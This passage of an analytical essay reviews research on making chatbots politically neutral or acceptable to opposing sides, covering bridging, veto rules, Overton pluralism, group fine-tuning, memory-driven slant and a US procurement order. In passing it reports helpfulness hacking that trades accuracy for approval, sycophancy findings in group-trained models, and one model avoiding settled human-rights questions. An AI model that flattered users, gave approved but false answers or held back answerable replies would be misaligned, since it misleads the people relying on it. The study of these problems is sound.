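New ratings would not reveal helpfulness hacking, however, because people on both sides might sincerely approve of a false reply. Predicted and real approval would then rise together while accuracy fell. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 29.7% of claims were inaccurate with the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, compared with 16.0% on average. Developers therefore need fact-checks that do not depend on raters' approval.

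Tests for distortion also need to count what a reply leaves out. A vague answer about global warming that contains no false claims would get a perfect score on a test that measures only the share of claims that are true. A better test would list the facts that a good answer should include and check how many of them the chatbot states correctly.

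## Whose agreement should count, and when should a reply aim for something else?

Training a chatbot to win approval from two opposing sides assumes that their approval is worth having and that each side should count equally. Neither assumption is obviously true, and someone also has to decide who the sides are.

### Why seek both sides' trust?

Stray and colleagues defend the aim by drawing on mediation research to argue that neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust. If each political camp relies on its own AI, the camps may no longer share enough information to settle other questions, so Stray and colleagues consider it an essential public good to have several models that nearly everyone trusts. They don't think every AI has to be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for models built for advocacy. They also point out that a mediator with close ties to one side can succeed,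 so people might come to trust a chatbot that openly favours a particular view.

Their case for equal approval borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own position in society. Someone who did not know whether they would support or oppose a police budget cut would have no reason to favour either side. But if 90% of the public support a policy and 10% oppose it, giving the two sides equal weight gives each opponent nine times as much weight as each supporter. Stray and colleagues say developers could instead make approval proportional to the size of each side.

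Another objection is that equal treatment helps preserve the imbalance when one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often smaller, so equal weight usually helps them. They add that favouring the weaker side would drive the stronger side away from the shared source, and that people often dispute which side is more powerful.

The first reply has exceptions, because some small groups are very powerful. If most of the public wanted higher taxes on the wealthy, equal approval would give extra weight to a minority that probably included many wealthy people. The second reply is more convincing for a chatbot that millions of people use, but it doesn't apply to one that a tenants' union builds to help its members argue with landlords. Stray originally described equal approval as a democratic default for when nobody has more specific knowledge, so it allows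 for such exceptions.

### Can a chatbot be neutral at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no chatbot can avoid favouring some political views. Moderate views are political positions too, so a reply halfway between left and right isn't neutral. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to hear everyone out civilly puts tolerance ahead of other values. Training data and raters also have biases, and a chatbot that is neutral on average can still slant a particular reply.

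They conclude that developers should look for approximations, and they describe eight.

| Approach | What it means | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | People may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | The reply can confuse people or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Replies are long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
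| Output transparency | It labels a slanted reply as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It cannot adapt to what a user wants |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | People may be swayed even if they know about them |
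| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | People may get contradictory answers |

Bridging combines reasonable pluralism with uniform neutrality, because it looks for a single reply for everyone that includes both sides' views. The impossibility argument is a weak objection to bridging, because two groups can approve of a reply equally even if, as Stray and colleagues agree, a chatbot can't answer a controversial question without taking some kind of view. The argument does show that "neutral" is a misleading description of such a reply, since anyone who believes that the other side deserves no hearing will correctly see it as taking a position.

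### Does aiming for consensus misread deliberation?

Critics of the Habermas Machine, DeepMind's system for writing group statements, object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises three of their papers, all from 2025. Volpe argues that the system rests on a misreading of the philosopher it is named after. Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus, and a system that optimises for agreement may undermine people's freedom to work out their own positions together. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already contains a view of what deliberation should accomplish. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that such technology depoliticises conflict by treating a struggle over interests and power as a technical problem.

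Tessler and colleagues answer some of these critics' points without naming them. They use "common ground" to mean things that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. A statement can therefore record where a group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. They also say that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise or reject. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view.

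This is a better answer to Volpe than to the other critics. People can reject a statement, but they did not choose the voting rule, and the machine still selects the statement it predicts they will rank highest. A statement that describes a disagreement clearly could lose to a vaguer one that everybody likes slightly more. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

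*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes scoring each statement on more than endorsement:

score = α · endorsement + β · coverage + γ · diversity − δ · erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion. Diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it leaves out important criticisms. Participants' representatives and the organisers would agree on limits for the four weights beforehand. Each statement would also need a line naming the remaining conflicts, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. The proposal is a blueprint, so it is unclear whether people would find the resulting statements more legitimate.

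A chatbot could easily adopt the line about remaining conflicts. For example, a reply about police funding could end by explaining that the two sides disagree about how much extra delay in emergency response is acceptable. The right to challenge a clause is much harder to copy, because the people whose views a chatbot describes usually don't see the reply.

### Who counts as a side?

Stray and colleagues gave participants two positions to choose from on each issue. Someone who wanted more money for both the police and social services had to pick the position that seemed closer, so their ratings counted towards a side they didn't really belong to. People with no opinion also had to choose, although they may be the readers who most need a good answer. A developer could treat these people as a third group and measure its approval separately.

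Some positions have so few supporters, or seem so repugnant to everyone else, that most people would not want a chatbot to present them as one side of a debate. Wikipedia's editors also have to decide which views are too fringe to include, but they can argue about one article at a time, while a chatbot has to answer whatever people ask. The headcount rule that Stray and colleagues suggest would include a repugnant position if enough people held it. They argue that suppressing a dangerous idea is likely to be a mistake once it has enough supporters to cause a recognisable controversy, partly because factions excluded from democratic processes tend to attack democracy. They make an exception for extreme cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

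The share of people who agree with a view depends on which population is counted. A view that 10% of people hold nationally may be the majority view in one region, and a chatbot with users in a hundred countries has no obvious population to count. On homosexuality, for example, a position that is fringe in one country may be the law in another.

Fisher and colleagues take a different approach, in which some questions should get a direct answer however many people object. They include practical questions about voting and 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When they tested older models on the human-rights questions, GPT-4o answered 64.6% directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints for 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%, so its caution about politics apparently extended to rights that the researchers considered settled. (GPT-4o also sorted the replies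 into categories, and agreed with people only 75% of the time in a small check.)

The two approaches conflict when many people reject a right. A headcount would treat these people as one of the opposing groups, and a chatbot trained for equal approval would then have to satisfy them. A developer who wants to prevent this has to choose some commitments in advance and seek approval only among replies that respect them. This would be a political choice, and the developer should say so openly instead of presenting it as a result of the ratings.

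Fisher and colleagues also consider the user's purpose. A chatbot should give the arguments for and against a conspiracy theory to someone who asks for them, but it may be right to refuse a question that assumes the theory is true, such as how long "they" can keep it secret.

### A veto for small groups

Under equal approval, a group making up 2% of the public has as much influence as everyone else combined if the developer recognises it as a side, and almost none otherwise. The veto rule that Chooi and colleagues propose avoids this choice because a group's power grows with its size and nobody has to define the groups beforehand.

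Suppose a model can write 100 different replies to a question, all equally likely. A group containing 30% of people can block a reply if there are at least 71 others that every member prefers to it. A group containing 2% can do so only if every member prefers all 99 others. Small groups can therefore protect themselves from the worst reply but have little say over the rest, and a group whose members disagree about which replies are worst may have no veto.

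Even this limited protection can matter. Chooi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one insult to a minority. The Schulze method would choose the insult if a slight majority preferred it, whereas a veto would let the minority block it.

To find a statement that survives every veto, a model first writes a large batch of statements. A randomly chosen person strikes out the one they like least, another random person does the same with those that remain, and so on until one is left. Chooi and colleagues measure how far a statement falls short of the guarantee with a number called the critical ε, where zero is best. A group can block a statement if it prefers a large enough share of the alternatives, and the critical ε is the smallest increase in that required share that would leave no group able to block the statement.

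The number of statements and strikes needed does not depend on population size, but it can be large. To have a 95% chance of finding a statement with a critical ε of at most 0.1, the formula in their proof requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many strikes. Their experiments with AI-simulated voters suggest that far fewer may be enough. When they drew 20 voters and 20 statements from 100 of each, a closely related veto method found statements with an average critical ε of 0.0014 or less on all six topics.

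The table compares this method with asking GPT for a common-ground statement about abortion when all the simulated voters were conservatives.

| How the statement was chosen | Average critical ε |
|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.001 |
| GPT, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.11 |
| Random choice | 0.18 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.28 |

Without information about the voters, which a chatbot usually lacks too, GPT did worse than chance.

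To offer this guarantee, a chatbot's developer would need a varied batch of replies to each question and a panel of people to strike out the ones they reject. Nobody could assemble a panel for every new question, so a reward model would have to predict what panel members would strike. The guarantee would then depend on those predictions, which may be least accurate for the people the guarantee is meant to protect. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate about the preferences of people who naturally write in non-standard English or another language. Small groups can also be missing from the panel, since a random panel of 100 has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

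Using the rule as a test would be more realistic. A developer could recruit a large panel with extra members from small groups, weight their answers to match the population, and check whether any group would block the chatbot's usual replies to a few hundred contested questions.

### Covering the range of reasonable views

A chatbot could also aim to include every reasonable view, even if some readers then like the reply less. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a study with 1,208 people and created a measure called the OvertonScore, which is the share of views within the window that a reply includes. If people hold five reasonable views about police funding and a reply covers two, it scores 0.4.

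*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between the OvertonScore and political neutrality in that study, so more neutral replies tended to cover fewer views. One plausible reason is that a reply can seem neutral because it says little, while a reply that covers many views contains more that someone could consider slanted.

Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore can only rise as a reply adds views, even though each addition makes the reply longer and may put some readers off. A chatbot could also raise its score by listing every view it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends also checking whether people hold the views or consider them defensible. Suppose people hold five views on an issue. One reply presents four of them, and another presents all five plus five that nobody holds. The second reply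 covers 100% of the views people hold, compared with 80% for the first, but half of what it presents is padding.

Developers can train models to cover a range of views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained this way covered more views than models that were only prompted to do so. The researchers scored the results automatically, and the absolute numbers depended heavily on the scorer. One comparison system's score went from 31.4 to 60.3 when they replaced the scoring model, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

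Covering a range of views suits a user who wants to learn about an issue, and it includes minority views that a reply aimed at equal approval from two sides may leave out. Someone who asks a quick question probably doesn't want five positions. A developer could also combine the two goals by requiring a reply to include the main views and then choosing the version that the least satisfied group likes best.

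### A different chatbot for each group

A developer could train a chatbot to answer as a particular group would, instead of looking for one reply that everyone accepts. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when developers do this. They used four small open models and 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group, they turned answers to Pew surveys into conversations and trained the models with DPO to prefer the group's most common answer. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning and a one-line prompt naming the group.

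DPO worked best, but only moderately well. On questions where groups differed, it raised the rate at which a group's model chose that group's most common answer from 29% to 41%. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and the match with Democrats improved by six percentage points more.

The researchers then tested the models for sycophancy, without telling them anything about the user's group. In some tests, the models replied to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In others, the researchers asked factual questions and then challenged the model's answers. Models trained on Republicans' answers became less likely to affirm the poster in all four cases. Models trained on Democrats' answers became more likely to do so in three of the four, but they abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged.

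Group training therefore made the models more sycophantic in some ways and less in others, and the changes depended on the group. A single average score would hide much of this. Nine of the 52 DPO models barely changed on average, even though at least one measure had shifted by more than a standard deviation.

Some of the changes may not be sycophancy, because a model that has learned one group's opinions about family duties will judge a family quarrel differently no matter who is asking. The researchers also trained each model only once, and no model had more than eight billion parameters, so larger chatbots may behave differently.

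Training on a group's most common answer also removes the disagreement within the group. A Republican who supports labour unions would get a chatbot that argues for what most Republicans think. The researchers had to leave people who leaned towards neither party out of the political groups, so those people got no chatbot.

### When the chatbot remembers the user

Commercial chatbots already adapt to individuals. ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations, which may reveal a user's politics. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the effect by auditing 160 people's own accounts in five states with competitive Senate races (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

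A browser extension sent ChatGPT each question four times from the same account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being shown whether memory was on. Because ChatGPT's answers can vary when a question is repeated, the researchers compared the difference between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers without it.

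Turning memory on increased the difference in slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (p < 0.001). Answers also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average (p < 0.05). When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT told users how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers. Sources and tone hardly changed, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

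These preliminary results suggest a small effect. If the effect is the same size for both parties, memory moves the answers that Democrats and Republicans get about 0.2 standard deviations further apart. Users would be unlikely to notice, since they don't see each other's answers. The audit did not measure whether people preferred the personalised answers or changed their votes because of them.

Fisher and colleagues count mirroring the user as a kind of neutrality because it gives people control and spares developers from imposing one slant on everyone. But Stray and colleagues say the purpose of neutrality is to give opposing sides a shared source, and mirroring works against that. Memory also gives users a different kind of control than an explicit request does. Someone who asks for the best case against a policy knows the answer will be one-sided, while the users in the Princeton audit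 had asked ordinary questions.

Personalisation and bridging can coexist if a chatbot adapts its explanations but not the balance of arguments. It could use simpler words for a teenager, or farming examples for a farmer, while including the same arguments. A developer could test this by collecting replies from Democrats' accounts with memory on and off and asking Republicans to rate them, and vice versa. If approval from the other party is lower with memory on, the chatbot is adapting more than its explanations.

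### When the government sets the standard

Governments can also decide what counts as neutral. The July 2025 US order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and ideologically neutral, which means not favouring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to put the principles into contracts and request documents from suppliers, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

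Under the order, the government, as the customer, decides whether a model meets the standard, based partly on what its developers intended and disclosed. Equal approval instead depends on how people on each side of an issue judge the replies, regardless of the developer's intentions. A model could therefore meet the order's standard even if half the public distrusted its replies, as long as nobody had deliberately built in a slant.

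DEI shows the difference most clearly. The order gives it as an example of a dogma, while Stray and colleagues include it among their 20 contested issues, with supporters and opponents of workplace DEI efforts as the two sides. A chatbot trained for equal approval would have to satisfy both sides equally. The order has no such requirement, and a future government could replace DEI with a dogma held by DEI's opponents.

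The order applies only to what the government buys, but it may also affect what the public uses, since companies often sell similar models to both. Fisher and colleagues note that the US Constitution's protection of free speech also covers companies, which limits how far the government can regulate their products' output. They prefer policies that encourage transparency and competition between models with different leanings. Models may vary less in their leanings if every large developer tunes them to satisfy the government.
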